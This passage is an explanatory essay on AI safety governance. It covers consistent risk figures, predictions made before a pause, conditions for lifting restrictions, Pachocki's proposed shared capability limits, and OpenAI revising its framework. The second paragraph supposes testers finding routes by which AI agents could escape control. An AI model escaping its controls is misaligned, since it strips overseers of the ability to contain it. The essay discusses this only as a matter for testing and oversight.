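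A board can limit claims about averted disasters by using one set of figures for every policy. If it values avoiding a catastrophe at $1 trillion, supporters can't use a higher figure for a restriction they favour. If it puts the total yearly risk at 1%, ten restrictions can't each remove 0.2 percentage points, because together they would remove twice the total risk.

It can also ask both sides for predictions before a policy begins. Suppose supporters of a pause give a 70% chance that testers will find a way for AI agents to escape during it, and sceptics give 20%. If the testers find one, the odds shift towards the supporters by a factor of 3.5, as much as they would after about 250 quiet years in the first example. This is evidence about the danger the pause addresses. To get evidence that the pause itself helps, supporters would also have to predict what the repairs would achieve, such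 as how often a new team of testers would find an escape route afterwards.

The conditions for ending a restriction need to be just as clear. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* criticizes Anthropic's delay because nobody outside the company saw the original start date, will see when training begins, or can decide when the security work is good enough. It accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something, because the company's share prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month and a false statement there would carry legal risk. An outside evaluator could hold the dates and the test for resuming, then publish whether the company kept to them.

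According to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that several developers agree on how to measure progress, on a capability level that none will exceed for now, and on what a developer must demonstrate before going further. One possible measure is how well a model predicts the next piece of text in a fixed collection. But developers use different data, and later training can make a model more capable without changing this score. Pachocki therefore favours combining several measures.

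A developer should be able to correct thresholds it fixed in advance if they turn out to be wrong, but it may also change them when they become inconvenient. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was revising its safety framework in August, just as it was finding that Astra might have reached a critical level under the existing one. The revision may have been an improvement. Outsiders could judge that more easily if OpenAI applied both the old and new rules to its next few models and published every case in which only the old rules would have stopped a release.
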